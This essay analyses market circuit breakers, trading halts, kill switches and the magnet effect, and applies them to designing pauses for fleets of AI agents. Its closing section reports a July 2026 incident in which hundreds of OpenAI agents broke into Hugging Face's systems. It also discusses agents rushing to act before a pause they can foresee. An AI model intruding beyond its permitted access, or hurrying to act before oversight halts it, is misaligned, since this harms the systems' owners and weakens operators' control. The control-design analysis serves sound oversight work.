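US markets opened sharply lower on Monday 24 August 2015, after fears about China's economy prompted a global sell-off. SPY, the large S&P 500 fund, was already down more than 5% before 9:30 a.m., according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The E-mini had fallen to its 5% limit. *US Equity Market Structure* (2015), by Novick, De Jesus and colleagues at BlackRock, called the day the first true opportunity to assess the reforms that followed the flash crash. BlackRock sells exchange-traded funds, which had some of the worst trouble that day.

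The single-stock rule paused trading repeatedly that morning. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 halts and attributes all of them to 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade like stocks. That figure is probably the total for all securities, because Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* quotes an SEC commissioner's estimate that funds accounted for more than 1,000 halts, or about 85% of the day's total, and 85% of 1,278 is about 1,090. On either count, the affected products were halted more than three times each on average, so five minutes was evidently too short for many of their prices to stabilize.

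Some funds also traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings, the chair of the SEC told the agency's investor committee. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to that value by buying whichever is cheaper, the fund or its holdings, and selling the other, as index arbitrageurs do with futures.

Halts make this trade risky. Suppose a fund share represents stocks worth $100 at their latest prices, and a fifth of those stocks by value have stopped trading. The share is worth $100 if they reopen at the same prices, but $96 if they reopen 20% lower. A dealer who buys the fund cannot sell the halted stocks to protect himself, so he may bid less than $96 or not bid at all. The fund's price then drops to the edge of its own band, and trading in the fund also stops. Anyone using the fund to hedge another position loses that hedge.

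It is hard to say how much of the disorder the halts caused. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that SEC staff also blamed market orders, which kept executing however far prices fell. Problems with the opening procedures also contributed, and a chaotic opening could have produced both the halts and the discounts. In December 2017, SEC staff still described a commissioned study of the effects on linked options and futures as exploratory (SEC, 2017).

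Even so, the day is the main evidence that many local halts can disturb prices that depend on one another. The rule halted each security separately, although a fund's price has little meaning without the prices of its holdings. The market-wide rule stops funds, stocks and futures together, but the S&P 500 did not fall far enough to trigger it.

A similar difficulty could arise if one AI agent gathers data, a second checks it and a third makes payments. Stopping only the checking agent might delay payments, which is tolerable, or let them through unchecked if the payment agent treats the lack of a response as approval. An operator would have to stop all three agents together or decide beforehand what each one does when the agent before it stops.

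### Controls on a single firm

A faulty trading program can ruin its owner without moving any one price very far. Suppose that every second, in each of 150 stocks, a program buys 1,000 shares at $20.02 and immediately sells them at $20.00. It loses $3,000 a second, or $10.8 million an hour. The price of each stock might hardly change, so no exchange would have a reason to stop trading. The fault would show only in the firm's own orders and accounts.

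On 1 August 2012, after a software update, the system at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, sent a flood of unintended orders. Knight lost hundreds of millions of dollars in less than an hour. Guillaumie and colleagues list Knight's "out-of-control algorithms" with the flash crash among the events that drew attention to orderly trading. Stopping the entire market would have been a poor remedy, because one firm was sending the orders and other traders could have carried on without it.

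SEC Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. The checks cover both the broker's own orders and its customers' orders. They must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look mistaken because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must keep direct control of these checks and cannot simply rely on a customer's assurance that its software is safe. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* lists these controls, limit up-limit down, and the market-wide rule among recent improvements to the market.

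The Market Access Rule was already in force when Knight's system failed. The SEC later charged the firm with violating it, partly because exceeding the firm's position limits did not automatically block new orders. The limits only appeared on a screen, so someone had to notice a breach in time to act on it.

European law covers both exchanges and trading firms. Under Article 48 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, trading venues must be able to reject orders beyond set price and volume limits, and to halt or constrain trading after a sharp price move on the venue or in a related market. RTS 6, a set of detailed technical standards for firms that trade by algorithm, requires each firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk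 or client was responsible for each order, since otherwise it might have to cancel everything to stop one program.

RTS 6 also requires firms to count how often a trading strategy repeats itself and to disable the system automatically after a preset number of executions. The system stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The limit triggers a human check after an unusual amount of repetition, without the system having to detect a mistake. The same rule would be easy to apply to an AI agent that sends emails or deletes files.

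| Layer | What the control measures | Who acts | How fast | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's checks under Rule 15c3-5 | Price and size of each order; total credit or capital at risk | Broker's system | Before the order reaches an exchange | The order, or all further orders above the limit |
| Repetition limit under RTS 6 | Number of times a strategy has executed | Trading firm's system | As soon as the count reaches the limit | The trading system, until staff restart it |
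| Kill functionality under RTS 6 | No set quantity; staff may judge | Trading firm | Immediately once the firm decides | The firm's unexecuted orders on any or all venues |
| CME's Stop Logic in 2010 | Price that waiting stop-loss orders would produce | Futures exchange | Immediately, for 5 seconds in the E-mini | Trading in one contract |
| Limit up-limit down | Price against its five-minute average | Exchanges | Blocks trades at once; pauses after 15 seconds, for 5 minutes | Trading in one stock on all US venues |
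| Market-wide circuit breaker | S&P 500 against the previous close | Exchanges | Once the index crosses a threshold, for at least 15 minutes | All stocks and linked products |

A control near the source stops a fault with the least disruption, but it can check only what that source is doing. On 6 May, a broker's check on each order could have passed the mutual fund's entire sale, because the fund intended to sell and its program split the sale into small orders. The danger came from the state of the market, which no check on a single order measures. Likewise, checking one AI agent against its own spending limit does not show how much ten thousand copies are spending from the same account.

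Cancelling orders also leaves completed trades in place. A firm that uses its kill functionality may still own millions of shares it never meant to buy, and it has to keep trading to sell them.

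## What happened to prices when trading was halted

The present US rule had its first real test in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The S&P 500 fell past the 7% threshold on four of eight trading days, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes. The index later traded below that threshold on all four days and closed below it on three. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts, so these declines don't show that the halts failed. Researchers have tried several ways to address this problem. South Korea has since had many more halts.

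### Four halts in eight trading days

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) has the fullest timeline. All percentages are changes from the previous day's close.

| Date | Trading stopped | Reopening auctions began | After the reopening | Low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | Rose to −5.5%, then fell | −8.01% | −7.6% |
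| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | Recovered a little, then fell | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | Resumed lower, recovered, then fell late in the day | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | Fell further, then rallied | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The drop at the reopening on 16 March is probably weaker evidence against the halt than it seems. Trading stopped about a second after the market opened, when the index still used Friday's closing prices for many stocks, so some of the drop may have been weekend losses not yet included in the index. The figures for 9 March have a similar flaw, because 28 companies in the index had still not traded that day when the halt ended, according to Connault.

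### How well the stops and restarts worked

The SEC asked the exchanges and FINRA to study the four halts, so the exchanges were judging their own rule. Their advisers came from six financial firms, including BlackRock, Morgan Stanley and Citadel Securities. However, most of the group's evidence on how the halts operated is counts and timestamps, which are less open to favourable interpretation than its judgement of whether the halts helped.

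The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds and about 900,000 series of options. Some options trades went through after the halts had begun, and the exchanges cancelled about 5,000 of them. The futures market was slower to stop, taking about a minute each time, because CME did not subscribe to the data feed that carried the alert. Its staff joined a conference call with the other exchanges and stopped trading by hand when they heard the announcement. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays, and CME let the trades stand.

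Every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The restart was quickest on 18 March, when every stock had already traded that day and firms had three recent halts to learn from. The reopening auctions were smaller than normal opening auctions, but for the three morning halts, the opening and reopening auctions together were about as large on average as the opening auctions in January 2020. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group took this as a sign that the halts had not driven buyers and sellers away. It also found that the five most active firms usually accounted for a larger share of the reopening auctions than of the opening ones, so an orderly restart depended heavily on a few firms taking part.

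Single-stock pauses after the reopenings also indicate how well the auctions set prices. If the auctions had set prices much too high, many stocks would soon have hit the bottom of their limit up-limit down bands. After most of the halts, more stocks paused at the top of the band than at the bottom, because prices initially rebounded. On 18 March the two numbers were about equal.

It is less clear whether people used the 15 minutes. The Brady Task Force had wanted to give investors time to gather information and decide, but programs now do most of the trading and can run an auction without a long break. Connault noticed moments during the 9 March halt when traders suddenly cancelled many orders together, with nothing else in the market to explain it. He thought people might have been stepping in, but said traders could best judge whether the pause was useful.

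In October 2020, CME changed its rules so that stock-index futures resume trading ten minutes into a halt. This gives stock traders five minutes of futures prices to guide them before stocks reopen. According to JD Supra's summary, the two markets resume together, but the exchanges' group cites CME's own filing for the change.

### Whether the halts calmed the market

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. It mainly measured quote volatility, or how much the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer moves from one second to the next. The group compared the four halt days with January 2020, when markets were quiet, and with the other trading days in the turbulent period between 24 February and 1 May. Volatility was unusually high on the halt days but fell quickly after the reopening auctions.

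The report is inconsistent about how far volatility fell after the halts. Its conclusions put volatility near the January level, but its detailed discussion says this only of funds and puts general volatility close to that of the other turbulent days. The detailed discussion is more believable because it includes the data. Its result is also more modest, since the market was still very volatile on those other days.

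A study of trades and quotes around the four halts by the World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade group, was more favourable. According to the federation's press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, returns steadied on average after trading resumed, selling pressure eased, and prices became more informative. Trading costs also fell, according to the study's abstract. But firms that supply buy and sell orders were more reluctant to do so after these halts than after single-stock ones.

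The federation's researchers compared the smallest companies in the S&P 500 with companies just outside it and found no significant difference in the effects of the halts. This helps to rule out the idea that index funds drove the results. The comparison can't show what a halt does, because the market-wide rule had halted trading in both groups.

In *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, Li and Yao (2023) found that prices became more volatile immediately after the market reopened. Spreads, the gaps between the best bid and the best offer, also widened, which made trading more expensive. Trading volume rose, with more buying of the stocks that had fallen hardest. On balance, Li and Yao thought the halts helped to stabilise the market.

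These findings may not conflict, since conditions can worsen for two minutes and still improve over ten. Guillaumie and colleagues studied single-stock halts in Europe for the EU's markets regulator. For each of several interval lengths, they compared the period before a halt with the period after it. The figures below are average changes for halted stocks, in basis points (hundredths of 1% of the price).

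| Period before and after the halt | Change in volatility | Change in spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | +0.39 (not statistically significant) | +3.44 |
| 5 minutes | −0.36 | +1.84 |
| 10 minutes | −1.70 | +0.79 |

On a €50 share, the spread widened by about 1.7 cents over the first two minutes but only 0.4 cents over the first ten. Volatility fell over the ten-minute window but not the two-minute one, so a study that looked only at the first two minutes would find that halts make trading more expensive without calming prices.

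The sample, however, is biased towards the calming result. The researchers analysed only 4,250 of the 8,896 halts in their data. They left out halts that came within ten minutes of another halt in the same stock, because they needed ten minutes of normal trading on each side. This was sensible for measuring spreads, but it removed many of the cases in which a halt had plainly failed to settle the price. The researchers acknowledge that these are also the clearest cases of market stress.

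On 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the EU, there were about 1,250 halts, more than half of them close to another halt in the same stock. When a stock was halted several times in a row, its spread was about 60 basis points narrower in the ten minutes after the last halt than in the ten minutes before the first. The method also contributes to this narrowing, because a halt counts as the last one only if no other follows within ten minutes.

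### Why before-and-after comparisons can mislead

When prices calm down after a halt, as they did after CME's five-second pause in 2010, they might have done so anyway, because halts start at unusually volatile moments. Suppose a stock typically moves by 10 cents a minute, then moves by 60 cents in one minute, and trading is halted. If it moves by 15 cents a minute after trading reopens, its volatility has fallen by three-quarters, but it might have fallen just as much without the halt.

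Three of the four US halts also began within six minutes of the opening. When the exchanges' group argued that the rule should apply from the start of the day, it described the first 15 minutes as often the most volatile. The three halts covered roughly that period, so some of the later calm might have come anyway. The halt of 18 March avoids this problem because it came at midday. But in the five minutes to 12:55 p.m., just before it began, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was close to its January level for most types of stock. The rule is partly meant for moments when buyers disappear, and by this measure they had not disappeared before this halt.

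News makes it hard to tell from closing prices how the halts affected the market. On 15 March the Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero, but the index still fell 12% the next day, sliding late in the session after President Trump said that the virus might not be under control until July or August. On 17 March the Fed announced support for short-term lending, the White House backed direct payments to individuals, and the index gained 6%. Trading stopped again on 18 March. Daily price changes this large could easily hide the effect of a 15-minute pause, whether the pause raised or lowered prices.

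Li and Yao used a difference-in-differences method, which is meant to remove influences of this kind. Suppose the average spread rises from 10 basis points to 16 in halted stocks and from 8 to 11 in a comparison group. The increases are 6 and 3 basis points, so the estimated effect of the halt is the difference, 3 basis points. This estimate is right only if both groups' spreads would have changed by the same amount without a halt. No US stock kept trading through the halts in March 2020, so an untreated group has to come from, for example, another day or another country, where traders were not facing the same news in the same 15 minutes.

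The halt days can also be compared with near misses, days on which the index almost reached the threshold, but large falls are too rare for the comparison to show much. The S&P 500 fell at least 7% below the previous close on only 16 days between 1962 and early 2021. Between the introduction of limit up-limit down and the working group's report, it fell by 6% or more on only five days. Four of them were the halt days, and the only near miss was 11 March 2020, when the index was at one point down 6.07%.

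### Better comparisons from single stocks

Single-stock halts are common enough to allow stronger tests. Many European exchanges reopen trading after a halt with an auction that ends at a random moment, so that traders can't time their orders to the last second. Some halts therefore last longer than others by chance. Brugler and Linton, in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (2014), used this kind of random variation to study halts in July and August 2011. If stocks trade better after longer auctions, the extra time is a likely cause, because chance decided which stocks got it. The method can show whether a longer halt works better than a shorter one, but not whether either works better than no halt, because every stock in the comparison was halted.

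According to the summary by Guillaumie and colleagues, a stock traded less efficiently after a halt caused by a falling price, but halts seemed to keep poor trading conditions from spreading to other stocks. If so, a study of only the halted stock would miss the main benefit.

After the flash crash, the SEC introduced single-stock halts for some groups of US stocks before others. Brogaard and Roshak (2016) compared stocks that had the halts with those that did not yet have them, and found that extreme price moves became rarer and less severe where halts were in force. This comes closest to showing that halts reduce losses. But it measures the effect of having a rule, including how traders behave when they know about it, rather than the effect of any single halt. It also concerns individual stocks, whose prices can be badly distorted by one mistaken order. A fall in the whole market more often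 reflects bad news about the economy, which a pause does not change.

Guillaumie and colleagues also tested whether the auction after a halt helps traders find the right price. They used the price trend before the halt to predict the price ten minutes after it, then measured how much of the prediction error the auction had already corrected. For large companies, the auction had corrected about 30% of the error, compared with about 12% in the ordinary midday auctions that some exchanges hold. This suggests that auctions after halts do help traders find the right price, though midday auctions usually take place in calmer conditions, when there is less news to price in.

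An exchange cannot leave half the stock market open during a crash as an experiment, but a company that runs a fleet of AI agents could test different pause lengths. After a minor fault, it could pause some copies for one minute and others for five, chosen at random, and compare the damage each group did afterwards. The comparison would be much less reliable if the agents depended on one another's work, because the copies that restarted early would be affected by those still waiting.

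### Korea's halts in 2026

Market-wide halts were too rare anywhere for much comparison until 2026, when the Korea Exchange had a series of them. The exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when the KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, has been at least 8% below the previous close for one minute. A ten-minute auction follows, and there are further thresholds at 15% and 20%, according to UA.News' *Trading halted in South Korea after KOSPI fell more than 8%* (2026). Unlike US exchanges, the Korea Exchange accepts only cancellations during the 20-minute halt, so buyers cannot place new orders until the auction.

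The KOSPI halt on 7 July was the sixth of the year and the twelfth in the exchange's history, according to India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker as South Korean Markets Reel* (2026). By 6 November the year's total was ten according to the Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), a report from the Yonhap news agency, and eleven according to several other outlets. Eleven is probably right, because Yonhap had called both the 13 July and 28 July halts the seventh of the year.

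Prices after these halts followed no clear pattern:

- On 28 July trading stopped at about 10:14 a.m., and the KOSPI went on to close 10.84% down, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Policy failure is behind roller coaster market*. The next day brought another halt.
- On 15 October trading stopped shortly after noon. The index closed 7.57% down, slightly above the level that had stopped it.
- On 6 November trading stopped at 9:03 a.m. The index was at one point down 8.7% but closed down 6.02%, according to International Business Times' *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*.

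The government held an emergency meeting on 6 November, so the partial recovery that day has the same problem as the American ones. Korea is also unusual because two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, make up more than half of the KOSPI by weight, so bad news about memory chips can stop trading in every other company on the market.

Korea also has a smaller safeguard, the "sidecar", which suspends automated program trading for five minutes in the direction the market is moving. It starts when a move of at least 5% in futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of large companies, lasts for one minute. Individual investors can still place ordinary orders, and futures continue to trade. By 30 July the exchange had used it 43 times on the KOSPI that year, compared with 26 times during the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit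 record high* (2026). On both 28 and 29 July, prices kept falling after a sidecar until trading stopped across the whole market.

Critics say that orders pile up during a sidecar's five-minute pause and flood in afterwards. That is plausible, but two bad days are poor evidence for it. The KOSPI had many more sidecars than full halts, so most sidecars were not followed by a full halt. That doesn't show that sidecars work, because some followed sharp rises and many of the falls might have stopped anyway.

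The sidecar is closer than the full halt to how AI agents might be paused, because it stops only automated trading. If a company paused its purchasing agents while its staff and its suppliers' software kept working, unfinished orders would build up in the same way, and the agents might place them all at once when they restarted.

The Korean halts have added more cases, but so far they have taught us little. They could eventually support a comparison of halted days with near misses, which the American record is too short for, since the KOSPI also had days in 2026 when it fell by 5% or more without reaching the threshold. By 23 November the index was 48.2% below its June peak, according to International Business Times' *Kospi Tumbles Over 3% as AI Sell-Off Triggers Sidecar Halt* (2026). A 20-minute pause was never meant to prevent a five-month decline, but the decline does limit what anyone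 can claim for the rule. Exchanges have good evidence that they can stop a whole market and reopen it in an orderly way, even several times in two weeks, but nobody has yet shown that investors lose less as a result.

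## How traders behave when they expect a halt

When a halt threshold is published, traders who expect a halt may sell while they still can, pushing prices towards the threshold faster. This is called the magnet effect. Something like it may have happened in October 1987, when a remark by the SEC's chairman about a possible halt set off selling. If the effect is strong, some halts happen only because the rule exists. Most economic models predict the effect, but the evidence from markets is mixed.

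### Selling early

Soon after the 1987 crash, some people suggested that traders who expect a halt will trade earlier to avoid being shut out. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) modeled this idea formally. In the model, some traders need to trade for reasons of their own, such as raising cash, and have two periods in which to do it. Without a halt rule, they spread their trades over both periods. If a halt might close the second period, they trade more in the first, even though they get worse prices.

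Suppose the market is down 6%, trading halts at 7%, and several funds together need to sell $2 billion of stock by the end of the day. If they sell $1 billion an hour, each sale lowers the index by half a percentage point and new buyers restore the price before the next, so the index is never down more than 6.5%. If the funds fear a halt and sell everything in the first hour, the index drops by a full point and their own selling triggers the halt.

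Early selling can also lead to more selling without any halt rule. In the model in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, some investors who don't yet need to sell do so anyway to get ahead of others who may sell later. A halt at that stage could prevent a pointless run, but the authorities may be unable to tell these investors from people who need the money.

### Why borrowers sell before a closure

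*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a more detailed model, in which the pressure to sell comes from borrowed money. An earlier version (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) follows two groups of investors through one trading day. They trade a single stock, which stands for the whole market, and can lend to each other. One group judges the stock's prospects correctly, while the other is too pessimistic by 2% a day. The first group, the optimists, starts with 90% of the wealth and borrows from the pessimists to buy more stock.

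Without a halt rule, the price S is a weighted average of what the two groups think the stock is worth:

1/S = w/A + (1 − w)/B

A is what the price would be if only optimists traded, B is what it would be if only pessimists traded, and w is the optimists' share of total wealth. The price stays close to A because the optimists own most of the wealth.

Suppose the model also has a rule that closes the market for the rest of the day once the price has fallen 5%. During the closure, a borrower cannot sell stock to limit his losses if more bad news arrives. Investors in the model will not accept any risk of losing everything, so nobody will enter the closure in debt. The optimists have to sell the stock they bought with borrowed money. Only the pessimists can buy it, and they pay no more than they think it is worth. When the market closes, the price is therefore the lower of A and B, however little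 the pessimists own.

The table gives a simplified example set a quarter of the way through the day. The pessimists value the stock 1.5% below the optimists, because three-quarters of the day remains. Earlier losses have cut the optimists' share of wealth to 80%. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out any effect of the rule on the price before the bad news arrives.

| | Optimists' value (A) | Pessimists' value (B) | Price without the rule | Price with the rule |
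|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | $102.00 | $100.47 | $101.69 | $101.69 |
| After the news | $100.00 | $98.50 | $99.70 | $98.50 |

The news lowers the price by 2.0% without the rule and by 3.1% with it. If the stock opened at $103.68, the 5% threshold is $98.50, so the market closes. Without the rule, the stock would be down only 3.8% and still trading.

In the full model, the price starts to drop earlier because optimists reduce their borrowing as a closure becomes more likely. Each piece of bad news then lowers the stock's value and makes a closure more likely, so prices react more strongly. In the 2017 calculations, volatility at the threshold reaches 6% a day if the market closes a quarter of the way through the session, and 4.5% if it closes three-quarters of the way through, since investors would be stuck for less time. Without the rule, volatility peaks at about 3.2%. The increase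 is largest when the pessimists own very little, because the price then has the furthest to move from the optimists' valuation to the pessimists'.

Chen and colleagues define the magnet effect as an increase in the probability that the price reaches the threshold within a given time, such as the next 30 minutes. Regulators who choose a threshold by counting how often past prices fell that far will therefore underestimate how often the new rule stops trading. In the model, the rule makes a gap of more than 6.5% between the day's high and low less likely, but a gap of 4.5% to 6.5% more likely.

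These results depend on borrowers having to sell. The main version of the model puts no limit on how bad the news can be during a closure, so even a small debt is dangerous. When the researchers added a limit, optimists could keep some of their loans. The rule then raised prices and reduced volatility when optimists held 90% of the wealth, reversing the main result, but the original result held when their share was 30% or 60%. Bad news also has much less time to ruin a borrower during a real 15-minute halt than during a closure lasting most of the day, so the 6% figure is a poor guide to the effect of a short halt.

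According to the 2024 article, whether a halt leaves investors better off depends on why they trade. Investors selling to reduce a risk they cannot bear are worse off if a halt stops them, while those selling because of a mistaken belief may be better off, because the halt interrupts a losing bet. To judge whether a halt does more good than harm, a regulator would need to know how many traders of each kind are in the market.

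### The test on US futures

The researchers tested their predictions on E-mini S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Because they measured the market's distance from the nearest threshold, they could use days without a halt. Vereckey summarises the results in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from MIT's business school. As the market approached a threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely. Volatility also rose faster the closer the market got.

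This fits the model, but a market that is down 6% is usually more volatile than one that is down 1%, with or without a threshold at 7%. The market also came close to the threshold on few days. Hui Chen, one of the researchers, told Vereckey that there were no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market as the index neared its threshold in March 2020. He thought trading would probably have been fine without the halts. If so, investors may have been selling quickly because of the pandemic, regardless of the rule.

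### China's rule of January 2016

China's regulators introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016 and suspended it a week later. It was tied to the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies that had lost 45% between June and August 2015. If the index moved 5% from the previous close in either direction, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved 7%, the market closed for the day.

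Jian, Zhu and colleagues give the times of the halts in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the index was down 7% by 1:33. On Thursday 7 January, the first halt began at 9:42 a.m., and the market closed for the day at 9:58. Regulators suspended the rule from the next day. The stock market lost more than 10% of its value over the four trading days the rule was in force.

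The thresholds were so close together that the first halt worked as a warning of the second. An index that reopens 5% down has to fall only another 2.1% to reach the 7% threshold. Under the US rule, the index has to fall another 6.5% after the first halt to trigger the second, which also lasts only 15 minutes.

As a rough calculation, suppose prices move at random, with a typical daily move of 3%, and half the trading day remains. The chance of falling another 2.1% before the close is then about one in three, while the chance of falling another 6.5% is about one in 600. So even if nobody rushed to sell, a Chinese investor who waited would have had a substantial chance of being unable to sell until the next day. The 15-minute halt gave every investor time to see this and prepare a sell order for the reopening. Once many had done so, the chance of a further 2.1% fall was much higher than one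 in three.

Chen told Vereckey that China needed a wider band than the United States because Chinese share prices normally move more. In a volatile market, a tight threshold leaves traders close to a halt more of the time, even though it can seem the cautious choice.

Jian and colleagues examined second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures to see whether the halt threshold itself attracted prices. As the index fell towards the threshold, ordinary volatility did not rise, and neither did the chance that the next price change would be a fall. However, sudden price jumps became more likely, especially downward ones. Traders also wanted to trade more, while the supply of orders to trade against did not change significantly. The researchers found no similar link between jumps and distance to the threshold in a period without the rule when the index moved far enough to have triggered a halt.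 This makes it less likely that a large fall alone explains the jumps, although the rule was in force for only four trading days.

*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also concluded that the halts failed to stabilise the market. It found that they delayed prices from adjusting to news and contributed to higher volatility.

### Why studies disagree

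*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists one study of China's market-wide rule that found a magnet effect and one that did not. Of the 33 empirical studies in its main table, 21 found the effect and 12 did not. The counts below divide these 33 studies in two ways, by market and by the data used.

| Studies | Found a magnet effect | Did not |
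|---|---|---|
| Stocks and whole stock markets | 19 | 9 |
| Futures | 2 | 3 |
| Prices during the day | 14 | 7 |
| End-of-day prices only | 7 | 5 |

Sifat and Mohamad consider the evidence weaker for futures than for stocks, possibly because futures usually have close substitutes. A trader who cannot sell one contract during a halt may be able to reduce his risk with another, so the halt does him less harm.

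Most of the studies concern single stocks, because market-wide halts are so rare, and many come from Asian exchanges with daily price limits. Under a price limit, as inside a limit up-limit down band, a trader can still sell if someone is willing to buy, but no one can sell during a halt. Results for price limits may therefore be weak evidence about the effects of a rule that stops the whole market.

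Researchers also look for different signs of the effect. A study in the survey found that traders in New York cancelled unusually many buy orders on 27 October 1997 as the Dow approached the threshold for its first halt. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined nine halts in six countries in March 2020. Prices moved faster as they approached the limit, and traders behaved more alike. But in most cases trading volume fell and the market became more stable, which would be unexpected if traders were rushing to sell. In these cases, a study would have found a magnet effect if it measured only price changes, but not if it measured only volume.

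A few studies even found that prices turned back near a limit. According to the survey, Arak and Cook (1997) found that US Treasury bond futures prices tended to reverse on mornings after large overnight changes, and slightly more so when they were closer to the limit. The survey also reports that *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found a moderate effect of the same kind in Shanghai stocks. Brogaard and Roshak found that extreme price moves became rarer in US stocks with single-stock halts. One interpretation is that traders avoid pushing a price to its limit.

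Most of this research also lacks a good comparison, since a price near its lower limit may keep falling because of the news that started the decline. Sifat and Mohamad credit only one group with trying to separate the magnet effect from this momentum. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can run the same market with and without a halt rule. In one by Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (2001), traders hurried their orders when a halt was near. Some traders therefore quite likely hurry, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many real halts they cause.

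### Triggers based on volatility

If traders watch the price to judge how close a halt is, one remedy is to base the trigger on something else. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) models a market in which the price depends partly on how likely investors think a halt is. When the price falls, a halt becomes more likely, which lowers the price further. With a price threshold, the model predicts that volatility rises before the halt and the price is drawn towards the threshold. With a volatility threshold, it predicts that volatility rises less.

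Suppose trading stops when prices swing by more than a set amount within five minutes. An index that slides smoothly from −4% to −7% over two hours comes no closer to a halt, so its holders have less reason to rush to sell. A sudden 2% drop might stop trading even if the index was up for the day. The drawback, as with limit up-limit down, is that a slow decline might never cause a halt. This may be acceptable to a regulator who wants to interrupt disorderly trading, but it may be unacceptable to one who wants firms to have time to settle their debts.

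A volatility trigger could still have a magnet effect. Traders can estimate volatility too, and if they rush to sell when it is high, they raise it further. Sifat and Mohamad make this objection to a related proposal, which would warn regulators or halt trading when a measure of one-sided trading gets too high. They argue that traders who expect a halt would trade early, making the market more one-sided and pushing the measure towards its limit. Lera and colleagues predict only that the effect would be smaller with a volatility trigger, and their prediction comes from a model.

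Another option is to make the halt harder to predict. According to the survey, Subrahmanyam (1997) later suggested giving regulators some discretion over when to stop trading, so that traders could not plan around an exact threshold. The Brady Task Force, however, wanted a published rule partly so that funds could plan for a halt in advance. In *Breaking news*, Winkelmann and Yao (2026) describe a similar conflict in E-mini futures, where they found that prices mostly overshot their fundamental value around breaking news. They argue that simple, transparent rules are attractive, but that stopping prices from adjusting immediately to news gives traders bad incentives.

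### When a rush is likely

A magnet effect can occur only if people or programs can tell that a halt is near, expect to lose something if it starts before they act, and have some way to act sooner. A fund with a large loan and a deadline meets all these conditions when the index is close to a published threshold. A long-term investor with no plans to trade that week has little reason to hurry, even if he knows the exact threshold.

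Traders also don't rush to trade before a halt if they don't know that anything is wrong. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated price falls caused by erroneous orders and found that halts limited the falls. The researchers applied this conclusion only to errors in single stocks and warned that a halt rule based on an index can sometimes set off a rush to sell.

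Many failures in a fleet of AI agents would resemble erroneous orders more than panic selling. An agent that deletes files because of a faulty update has no reason to delete them faster when a pause is near. Agents are more likely to rush before a pause if they have deadlines and can see how close it is, so designers would need to decide whether agents should know their thresholds. Hiding the threshold from the agents would not be enough if the companies using them could still see it.

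Suppose a rule pauses every copy of a purchasing agent when 2% of its orders fail within ten minutes. The failure rate reaches 1.8%, and a company that needs supplies by noon tells its agents to place the whole day's orders at once. If many companies do this and overload the suppliers' systems, more orders fail and trigger the pause. If the failures have nothing to do with volume, the rush doesn't make a pause more likely, but the agents still place more orders while something is wrong.

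## How much harm a pause could prevent in a fleet of AI agents

A pause prevents only the harm that agents would have done after it took effect. That amount depends on how many copies are at fault, how fast each one does damage, and how long they would otherwise have kept running. This arithmetic can be checked against an incident in July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

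### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose N copies of an agent each take h harmful actions an hour, and all of them stop after D hours. The number of harmful actions before the halt is

N × h × D

In a hypothetical fleet, 10,000 copies of an agent each send six wrong payments an hour. Together they send 10,000 wrong payments in ten minutes and 240,000 in four hours. An automatic halt after ten minutes therefore prevents 230,000 wrong payments if staff would have needed four hours to stop the agents by hand, but none if the fault would have cleared up by itself after five minutes.

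The delay is the time it takes to detect the fault, decide to stop, and send the stop command to every copy. An automatic rule mainly removes the time spent deciding. Suppose the company took two hours to notice the fault, an hour and 50 minutes to decide, and ten minutes to stop the copies. Automating only the decision would cut the delay from four hours to two hours and ten minutes, which would still leave 130,000 wrong payments. To cut the delay to ten minutes, the company would also have to notice the fault much sooner, which depends on the signal it monitors.

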